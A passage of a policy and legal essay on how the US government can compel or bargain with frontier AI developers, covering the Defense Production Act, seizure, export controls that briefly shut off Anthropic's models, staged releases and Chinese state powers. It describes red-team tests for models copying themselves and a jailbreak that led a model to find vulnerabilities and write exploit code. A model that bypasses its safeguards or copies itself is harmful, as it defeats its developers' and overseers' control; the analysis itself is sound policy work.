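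When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts. They can arguably still place rated orders under certain existing contracts, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's note *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Some provisions never expire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) explains. They include the government's power to review foreign investments and a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it breaks other contracts to obey an order under the Act.

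These frequent renewals give Congress leverage over how presidents use the Act. After Hegseth's threat, the Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that turning the Act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). The Pentagon could therefore lose a power it routinely uses for ordinary purchases because of a fight with one AI developer.

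### The reporting duty of 2023

The government has used the Act on AI developers once. In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which used Title VII to make companies report on their largest models. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, probably more than anyone had used by then. Developers had to report when they planned to train such a model, how they protected its weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which people try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as helping with a biological weapon or copying itself to other computers.

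The duty was fairly light. As Hastings-Woodhouse points out, it never required companies to run particular tests or report particular abilities, so a company that ran few tests had little to report. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The episode makes it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But it only weakly supports using the Act for anything beyond reporting, because handing over test results is a much smaller burden than handing over a model, and no court ruled on even the reporting duty. Republicans had called that duty overreach, yet the order Hegseth threatened a year after the duty was repealed would have been far more coercive.

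### Ordering an existing model

Suppose a developer sells a closed model to businesses and government agencies under contracts that ban mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon sends the developer a rated order for the same service other customers get.

This is the government's strongest case, because the developer plainly makes the product and sells it to others, and agencies ordinarily use Title I to put defence orders first. The order would also be useful if the developer were short of computing power and had to choose which customers to serve.

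The developer's best objection is that the Act lets the president compel a company to accept an order only so that defence work gets priority. If the developer can serve every customer at once, nobody needs priority, and the order is just a forced sale. I doubt this would succeed, because a court would be reluctant to let the developer refuse the Pentagon as a customer when the Act entitles the Pentagon to priority over other customers.

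The developer could make a stronger case by arguing that it does not sell what the government has ordered. A Commerce Department regulation lets a supplier reject a rated order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. A company that sells answers from its own servers could say that it does not supply model weights. The regulation also lets a supplier refuse an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. That seems to cover a new model that only the developer's staff have used, which may be the model the Pentagon wants most.

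A rated order is therefore a good way to get ordinary paid use of a released model, but it is doubtful that one would secure custody of the weights or early access to the next model.

### Dropping the contract restrictions

The Pentagon might instead order the same model but reject the two bans. Rozenshtein thought Hegseth probably wanted this from Anthropic. Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026), lawyers at the firm Jones Walker, describe the threat differently, as an attempt to make Anthropic redesign its product's safety architecture. Rozenshtein's reading fits the ultimatum better, because Hegseth asked the company to accept "all lawful uses", which is a contract term.

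The government can argue that the product is the same because its weights and abilities don't change, only the buyer's promises. It can add that the allocation power lets the president set conditions, and that removing a usage policy can be one of them.

The developer can reply that its restrictions are part of the service, and that it sells no one an unrestricted version. The regulation supports this reply, because it lets a supplier reject a buyer who is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". It also bars the supplier from giving rated orders worse terms than comparable unrated ones. The rules seem to assume that the government will be served first, but on the same terms as everyone else.

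But this argument is weaker for a developer that already varies its terms by customer. Anthropic had given the Pentagon a looser usage policy than it gave the public, so it could not easily claim that one fixed policy defined the product. And the Commerce Department could direct Anthropic to accept the order anyway.

The lawyer Charlie Bullock, whom Rozenshtein cites, thought neither side had "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. That seems right about the wording of the Act, but a judge would also notice how little the power has been used. Some experts told the news agency AP that using the law in this way would be unprecedented. If other developers had already agreed to supply similar models without the bans, the government would find it harder to explain why it needed to compel this one.

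### Ordering the developer to retrain it

Removing only the contract restrictions would leave the model's trained refusals in place, so in the third order the Pentagon tells the developer to retrain the model until it stops refusing. This order depends much more than the first two on whether the Act can make a company produce something it does not sell.

The government could argue that retraining a model is covered by the Act's definition of "services", which includes the development of a critical technology item. According to Baker, the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both taken the view that the government can make companies accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make.

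Baker himself thinks the Act does not go that far. If Congress wanted to require this, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The regulation on items not supplied supports his reading. So does the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects Congress to clearly authorize any vast new executive power. The Court had recently used the doctrine to strike down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs. The government could answer that Congress wrote the Defense Production Act to let presidents direct industry, but forcing a company to redesign a product goes much further than putting one order ahead of another.

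The nearest comparison is the FBI's attempt to make Apple write software to unlock an iPhone. The government would have a better case against an AI developer, because the All Writs Act, which it used against Apple, only fills gaps in court procedure, while the Defense Production Act expressly gives the president power to compel production. But the burden on the developer would also be greater, because it would have to create and maintain a whole version of its model that does what the company thinks is wrong. Apple could have written its software for one phone and then deleted the software.

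### Is retraining compelled speech?

The First Amendment generally stops the government from making people say things they don't believe. A developer could argue that deciding what a model will and won't say is like editing a publication, and that an order to remove the model's refusals would force the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted that some choices about which posts to show on social media are protected expression, although several justices questioned how far that principle extends.

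*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms that developers write but not a model's weights. If so, the government could argue that forcing a developer to change the weights doesn't compel speech. But to change them, the developer's staff would have to write or choose examples of the answers the Pentagon wants, which looks more like speech. The Pentagon could weaken this objection by supplying the examples itself.

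Two Supreme Court decisions show how the argument might go. In 2006 the Court upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities whose law schools shut out military recruiters. It reasoned that hosting recruiters was conduct rather than speech, and that nobody would think a school agreed with everything they said. The public would likewise not blame a developer for a classified military model's answers, because it would never see them. But in 2023 the Court held that Colorado could not make a website designer create wedding sites that conflicted with her beliefs, and retraining a model is closer to creating something than to hosting recruiters.

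I think the argument about the Act is stronger than the one about speech. Judges usually avoid a constitutional question if they can decide a case by interpreting a statute, and here they could hold that the Act does not clearly allow the order.

A developer facing any of these orders would probably comply under protest, because of the criminal penalties, and ask a court for an emergency halt, which it might get within days. It might also give in before an order arrived. Baker writes that "sometimes the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage", and the threat of an order can pressure a company almost as much when the law is uncertain as when it is clear. But the uncertainty is also a risk for the government, because it cannot make the same threat again if it loses in court.

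### The steel mills and the limits on seizure

A president who found the Act too weak might claim the power to seize a developer without it. Harry Truman claimed such a power over steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War. A strike was about to stop most American steel production, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and that neither authorized the seizure.

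Judges now rely mainly on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought presidential power was strongest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had said nothing, and weakest when the president acted against Congress's wishes. In 1952 Title II of the Defense Production Act allowed some seizures, but the government said the Title II procedure was too slow for the crisis. Congress let Title II expire the next year. A president who seized an AI developer today would be claiming a power that Congress had granted and then taken back, which is close to Jackson's weakest case.

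The selective service law, best known for the military draft, still contains an older seizure power. It lets the president take over a plant that refuses an order for certain military articles or materials. Congress wrote it with factories in mind, and a court would have to decide whether it covers a model in a data centre.

*Youngstown* restrains presidents but not Congress, which could pass a new law, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. Legal challenges also take time. The government controlled the steel mills for most of the eight weeks before the Court ruled, and then gave them back. A court could order officials to delete a copied model, but it would have trouble verifying that they had, and it could not undo what they had already done with the model or learned from it.

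### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation, normally the property's market value. Paying compensation does not make an unlawful seizure lawful. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, and the weights of a closed model would probably qualify.

The compensation owed would depend heavily on what the government took, because courts base it on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain. Taking over a whole frontier developer could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If officials took only a copy of the weights and kept it secret, the developer would still have its model and its other customers, and might be entitled to little more than a licence fee. Compensation would be much higher if the copy leaked and competitors began to use it.

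The developer's customers would have little protection. In the First World War the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output of plate for a year. In 1923 the Supreme Court held that the government owed nothing to a buyer who had lost a valuable contract with that company as a result. A business that lost its AI service because the Pentagon had taken the computing capacity might also get no compensation from the government.

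Compensation is therefore a serious obstacle to nationalising a developer but a small one to copying its AI model. In the bargaining model, the state's cost of compelling, *K*, is much lower for copying than for nationalisation, and the developer's main protection against copying is that no law clearly permits it.

### Buying shares

The government can avoid most of these legal problems by becoming a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded to the company but not yet paid. Intel could in principle have refused, but it needed the money, and two weeks earlier Trump had publicly demanded that its chief executive resign.

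The Intel stake gave the government little formal control. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Similar terms at an AI developer would bring a share of the profits and perhaps some informal influence, but no right to the model weights. The government also has less to offer frontier developers. It had promised Intel billions in grants, while frontier developers raise most of their money from private investors.

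A "golden share", which carries special vetoes, could give the government more control for less money. The government got one in U.S. Steel in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president block certain decisions, including moving production abroad. A golden share in an AI developer might let the government veto the release of new models or the sale of weights. But the government got the U.S. Steel share through its power to review foreign takeovers, which it can't use on a developer whose owners aren't selling to foreigners.

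Trump was reported in June 2026 to be interested in government stakes in leading AI developers, but this does not seem to have led to a deal. The Cairo Review calls it an "apparent proposal" and gives no terms, and there have been no reports since of the government acquiring shares in any of these developers.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, released as a discussion draft in March, also refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). According to *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), a critique from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, the draft would require the Energy Department to study the subject. The Cairo Review describes the wording as an early sign of contingency planning, which seems about right. A study would give the government no power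 to take anything, though it might leave officials with a plan ready for Congress after a disaster.

### Guarding the weights

Developers may want the government's help with security even if they resist its other demands. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that private companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing their weights without government help. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington must take responsibility for these companies' security instead of leaving it to private business decisions.

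Most of the government's existing powers over a developer's security apply only if the developer wants something from the government. A company needs a facility clearance to do classified work, and to get one it must let the government vet its senior managers and limit foreign influence over the business. The government can later withdraw the clearance, and courts seldom second-guess such decisions. But a developer that doesn't want classified contracts need not apply, and even a developer with a clearance doesn't have to vet everyone who trains its commercial models. Requiring that would probably take a new law.

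Officials also have some power over developers that take foreign investment. Under a permanent section of the Defense Production Act, a government committee reviews foreign investments that might threaten national security. It can demand conditions, such as limits on what an investor may see, and the president can block the deal. This power could matter to the several frontier developers that have raised money from Gulf state funds. It would not let officials rewrite the security rules of a developer with no relevant foreign investment.

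Government help with security can also change who controls a model. If a developer moves its weights to a government site because its own is too easy to break into, officials may end up deciding who can enter the building and copy the files. The developer agreed to the move, but it may find it hard to leave, especially if the government later decides that no private site is safe enough.

### What each power could deliver

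The powers reach different levels of access, and the ones with the clearest legal basis reach the lowest.

| Power | What it could deliver | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Rated orders | Paid use ahead of other customers | The developer can say it does not sell weights or unreleased models |
| Allocation | Use without contract restrictions, or a share of scarce computing | Courts have hardly tested it |
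| Compulsory information | Training plans and test results | It gives no use of the model |
| Financial incentives | Secure computing, or a model adapted for the state | The developer has to want the money |
| Seizure with compensation | Custody of the weights, or ownership | It needs a clear statute |
| Minority shareholding | Income and some influence, or vetoes if negotiated | It gives no right to the weights |
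| Clearances and investment review | A say over staff, sites and investors | Both depend on the developer's own choices |

None of these powers gives the government general authority over when a developer releases a model. A golden share might, if a developer agreed to one. The government instead used export controls to restrict new models in June 2026.

Directing how a model is trained is the hardest level of access to compel, even if a court upheld the order. The Pentagon could require that a model stop refusing certain requests and could test whether it had. It would be harder to specify a good solution to an unsolved research problem, or to prove that a team had not done its best.

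The government also could not make the researchers stay. Title I excludes employment contracts from the orders it lets the president impose, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude. An order under the Act would bind the company, but the people who know how to train its next model could still resign.

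## Government access before release since June 2026

Until June 2026, American developers decided when to release their models, and the government tested the models they chose to show it. That month the government held up the newest models of two developers, using an export order for one developer and a request for the other. By July, officials were reportedly also choosing which customers could get such models first.

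### Testing by agreement

In 2023 the Biden White House got leading developers to promise to test their models before release, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a law firm's note. Anthropic and OpenAI later agreed to give the standards agency NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests or include every frontier developer. They also left developers free to release a model regardless of the test results.

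In April 2026 Anthropic decided on its own not to release Mythos Preview generally because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Anthropic instead gave the model to a small group of organisations for defensive work through Project Glasswing, and later added about 150 more. OpenAI had a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model, and each company picked its group's members.

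These lists gave the two companies unusual power. A bank on a list could repair its systems before its competitors knew they had a problem, and a spy inside a member organisation could obtain one of the best hacking tools in the world. The government therefore had good reasons to want a say in who was on the lists.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump was due in May to sign an executive order on government access to AI models before release, but he postponed it, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. In the abandoned draft, the government asked developers for 90 days of early access. In the order Trump signed on June 2, it asks for up to 30. The difference matters to developers. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 and 63 days later released the stronger Mythos 5, so a 90-day review of the first model would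 have been unfinished when the second was ready.

A developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides using the classified benchmark, after consulting the White House's cybersecurity and science advisers and other officials. If the model qualifies, the government's 30 days of access come before the release to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together.

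A developer that wanted its partners to have a model on October 1 could therefore give it to the government on September 1. The order sets no length for the partners' stage and no conditions for general release, so the developer could sell the model to everyone on October 2.

The government must protect the developer's secrets during the review, but the order gives nobody a right to sue if the government fails to do so. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that a developer would also struggle to dispute the NSA's label, because the record is classified and the order defines no standard for the decision.

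The process covers only hacking, so a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify it for review. The Congressional Research Service adds that developers may decline to take part and that the review may be too short to find every danger. The public may also learn less than before. The order divides testing among several security agencies instead of putting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's testing office, in charge. Days after the order, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

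The order says that it does not create a mandatory licence for frontier models, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute authorising it. But the order also preserves all of agencies' existing legal powers, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them. The Center for American Progress says the administration's actions starkly contradict the order's text. The two were legally compatible, but a developer that had read the order as a promise not to interfere with releases would have felt misled.

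### From release to shutdown in three days

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute helped look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. CEPA, a think tank, therefore describes the model as "reviewed and cleared by the government", but Anthropic mentions only testing.

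Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Amazon's researchers prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Anthropic must get a licence before transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic shut off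 both models for everyone that night.

The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Both accounts could be mostly true if the administration asked Anthropic to act and Anthropic thought the problem too small to justify a recall.

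Anthropic's later tests support its view of the jailbreak. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which no American order could withdraw. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others can check, and the government has published no evidence of its own.

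Fable's reliance on safeguards gave the government a better argument than the jailbreak itself did. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to sell without them, so public safety depended on their working. As the Center for AI Safety points out, if people could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable would carry the risks that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos. An official who had just learned of one bypass could reasonably fear a worse one. This was a good reason to ask for more tests, but a weaker reason to cut off Fable worldwide without first showing Anthropic the evidence.

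### What ended the order

Over the following two weeks Anthropic and government officials met to discuss the safeguards. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. The letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations named in an annex, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use Mythos again. The restrictions on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of organisations "at any time".

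The Commerce Department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to GovConWire.

Anthropic had made one technical change in the meantime, training a new classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous requests. By the company's account, the classifier stops Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extremely strong. If so, the government withdrew a product that its own testers considered well protected, and got a modest improvement in its safeguards.

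The government gained more from the promises that Anthropic announced on the same day:

- early access to new models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and Anthropic staff to help with the tests;
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks, and threat reports before publication;
- dedicated research teams and a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing;
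- work on a common, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some of this continued earlier cooperation, and Anthropic does not say which parts it would have offered anyway. But the first promise goes further than the executive order by covering any ability relevant to national security, not only hacking.

Export law gave Lutnick no power to demand any of these things. He could only stop Anthropic from supplying foreigners, but doing so had shut down all of its business in two products, so he could offer to let that business resume in return. The Defense Production Act might let the government order a model but gives it no clear way to block a release. The power to block a release may therefore be more useful for getting access than the power to order a product, because the developer loses money every day until it agrees.

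The order's force depended on Anthropic being unable to sort its users by nationality. A developer that could sort them could keep its American customers during a dispute and would have less reason to settle quickly. It would still have to cut off its foreign researchers, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and it might need them to fix the problem.

### Is using a model an export?

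Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds for Lutnick's letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

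Under the "deemed export" rule in American export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule would fit fairly well if Anthropic gave a Canadian engineer in San Francisco a copy of Mythos's weights. It fits a Canadian customer much less well, because the model runs on Anthropic's computers and she receives only its answers to her questions, not the weights or source code.

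In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said its rules did not apply to this sort of remote use as long as the customer received no technology or source code. Companies that sell software over the internet have relied on those opinions ever since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. Treating a model itself as controlled technology was also new. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have covered model weights, but the Trump administration dropped it.

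The government could reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because foreign companies can query a model millions of times and train their own on the answers, a practice known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the regulations exclude finished software from the deemed export rule even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out its source code. Another possible reply, raised by Rozenshtein, is that some of the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology, for instance when they explain how to build tools for a cyberattack. This argument is better because the customer does receive the answer. But Lutnick's letter controlled the models as a whole and identified no such answers.

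The order was also much broader than the risk described in the regulation. Concern about Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not explain a licence requirement for every foreigner, including Britain's government testers. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worry, but says a worldwide requirement on these grounds is unprecedented.

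No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have it set aside but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic negotiated, which was probably faster than suing, since its injunction against the Pentagon's supply-chain designation had taken 23 days and this whole dispute lasted 18. The government therefore kept a legally doubtful power that it could threaten to use again, as it had with export controls on encryption in the 1990s.

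The power is also easy to use. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce can impose a licence requirement through an is-informed letter without their formal approval.

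### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI planned to put its GPT-5.6 models on general sale on June 26. At the government's request, it instead began with a limited preview for "a small group of trusted partners", according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The request followed concerns from the White House's cyber and science offices, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) report in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI shared the names of proposed customers with officials, who gave feedback.

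Sol, the strongest of the models, had not reached OpenAI's highest danger level for hacking. In the company's tests, Sol found flaws in two web browsers but did not produce a complete, working attack on its own. The government may have been more cautious than OpenAI, or it may have wanted time to examine the model itself.

On July 8 the administration gave OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted by the Center for American Progress.

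| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence, under threat of penalties | Asked for a limited release |
| When it acted | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody for two weeks, then approved organisations for Mythos only | Approved partners |
| How long general customers waited | From June 12 to July 1 | From June 26 until at least July 8 |

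OpenAI described its decision as a short-term step and the best way to reach a wider release within weeks. It also publicly objected to making the process permanent, saying that it keeps the best tools from customers, including those who defend networks. OpenAI could have written this whether it had no choice or was cooperating voluntarily and wanted to make clear publicly that its cooperation had limits.

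The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that same day that the supposedly voluntary programme was a licensing regime. Dean Ball called it an "informal" one with no consistent rules. The programme does have the main features of a licence, since OpenAI waited for officials to approve its customers and then its launch. But the delay was shorter than the 30 days in the executive order, and OpenAI got its approval. The critics' objection to the missing rules is stronger, because a company that had been refused would have had no published standard to appeal to.

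### Who chooses the trusted partners

Partners were supposed to be chosen jointly, but in mid-July CNBC reported, citing two anonymous people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could have the newest models. ChinaTechNews reprinted the report as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). In *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, Constantin (2026) linked the change to a White House programme called Gold Eagle and wrote that the Glasswing and Daybreak lists now required government approval.

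A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. This is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's statement two weeks earlier that the government had worked to "approve" Fable. The official may have meant that no law requires approval, or that choosing the first customers is different from approving a release. The second distinction matters little in practice if the partners' stage has no fixed end, because whoever controls the list of partners also controls the release.

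By September the White House had scaled Gold Eagle back, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

At the beginning of August, officials finished the framework that the executive order had called for. On August 4 they presented it at the White House to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others, which agreed to it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it and that smaller AI labs were unhappy. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers had examined Fable before its release.

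The government has some reason to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to score just under the threshold, and a foreign intelligence service could learn what Americans consider dangerous. These risks do not explain why the government has to hide the length of the review, the rules for choosing partners or the way to appeal. A small developer that was not at the meeting cannot plan a launch without knowing these rules.

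Secrecy also makes favouritism hard to detect. The Center for American Progress imagines the government letting one political party use a new model before an election while denying it to the other. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. But the administration was fighting Anthropic in court when it restricted the company's models, and it reportedly had no plans to restrict competing models with similar abilities. A published standard would have made it easier to tell whether security concerns or hostility towards the company motivated the restrictions.

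The framework exempts open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This is odd on security grounds, because officials cannot withdraw an open model once it is released. The exemption makes more sense if the government mainly wants American open models to compete with Chinese ones, or if it expects open models to stay less capable than the closed models it worries about.

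### Three bills in Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with a law. Members had put forward three major proposals by early December, none of which had passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how much further they go:

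- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. The government could also require limits on how fast models' abilities grow.

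The MONITOR Act would explicitly create the kind of licence that the executive order disclaims. The SAFE AI Act would reach a higher level of access, because limits on a model's abilities would affect how its developer trains it. But most of that Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and Anthropic replaced its strongest model in two months. Even if Congress acted soon, officials would have to rely on their existing powers for several generations of models.

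Developers may fare no worse under a law than under informal requests. On the day it received Lutnick's letter, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Unlike an informal request, a statute can bind a company's competitors equally and let the company challenge a decision in court. Large developers may also welcome licensing because they can afford it more easily than small ones, so their support for it isn't purely a concession.

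### Early notice of a discovery

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, and had told the American government before telling the public. The executive order does not mention this kind of disclosure. The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers.

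Three days earlier, the NSA had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to those standards. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

The executive order covers access to models, not what developers discover with them, so its text did not require this notice. The companies still had good reasons to give it, since they use the same internet as everyone else and people would have blamed them for the enormous damage that careless publication could have caused. Two companies brought the NSA this result in 2026 without any public sign of pressure, whereas around 1980 the agency had to persuade academics one by one to show it less important papers on cryptography.

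Early notice is very valuable to the NSA, which both breaks codes and protects them. It can repair American systems first, and it could also use a weakness against foreign systems until their owners repair them. The government could not have forced the companies to report a discovery it did not know they had made. Officials therefore have a reason to stay on good terms with developers, because a company that expects a shutdown order when it reports a danger may look less hard for dangers or take longer to report them.

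### How voluntary is it?

Developers would probably give the government early access for testing even if it could not threaten them. They were doing so before June, and the arrangement is a fairly small burden. The government's testers may find a flaw before a criminal does, and a developer can tell nervous customers that outsiders have examined its model. Developers also face ordinary commercial pressure to take part. Levi and colleagues point out that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning federal contracts, getting government help with cybersecurity and being chosen as trusted partners.

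Developers lose much more when they delay a launch and let officials choose the customers. Each week of delay loses sales and gives competitors time to catch up, and customers the government rejects may go to another developer. OpenAI accepted this for a short time but said it did not want the practice to last. The threat of a shutdown seems to have influenced its decision. OpenAI received the request within two weeks of the order that had shut off Anthropic's models, and it could see that refusing might lead to a similar order.

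Kessler came close to confirming this in July. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order. He claimed no power to make anyone submit a model, but he meant that a developer who skipped the voluntary process might be unable to sell its model abroad. After June, every developer knew that such a restriction could keep it from selling the model at all.

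In the bargaining model described earlier, the developer's cost of conceding, *c*, is low for testing access and might even be negative, so the government can get it without a threat. For control over release dates and customers, *c* is much higher, but the June order showed that *K*, the government's cost of compelling, could be very low. It took one letter, and Anthropic gave way within three weeks. *K* was not zero, since parts of the NSA lost a tool they were using and allies learned that Washington could switch off a model they relied on. It might rise if officials used the power often, because foreign customers would leave and a court would eventually have to decide whether using a model is an export.

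## China's control over its private AI developers

Private companies also build most of China's leading AI models, but they have much weaker protection from the state than American developers do. Chinese courts answer to the Communist Party and cannot strike down national laws, so a developer there could not expect a ruling like the one Anthropic won in San Francisco. In the bargaining model, *K*, the state's cost of compelling a developer, is therefore much lower. If a low *K* were enough for compulsion to replace bargaining, this should already have happened in China.

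### The duty to assist intelligence work

Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Intelligence officers could ask a developer for users' conversations or a copy of an unreleased model, and the law does not require them to go to court first. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. The law also requires the agencies to respect the rights of organisations, but it sets no clear limit on the help they can demand.

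There is no public record of officials using this duty against an AI developer. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official produced no order compelling that support, and the word "willingly" suggests none was needed.

### Registering a model

Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their service before offering the Chinese public generative AI that could influence public opinion. This requirement covers nearly any chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, runs the process.

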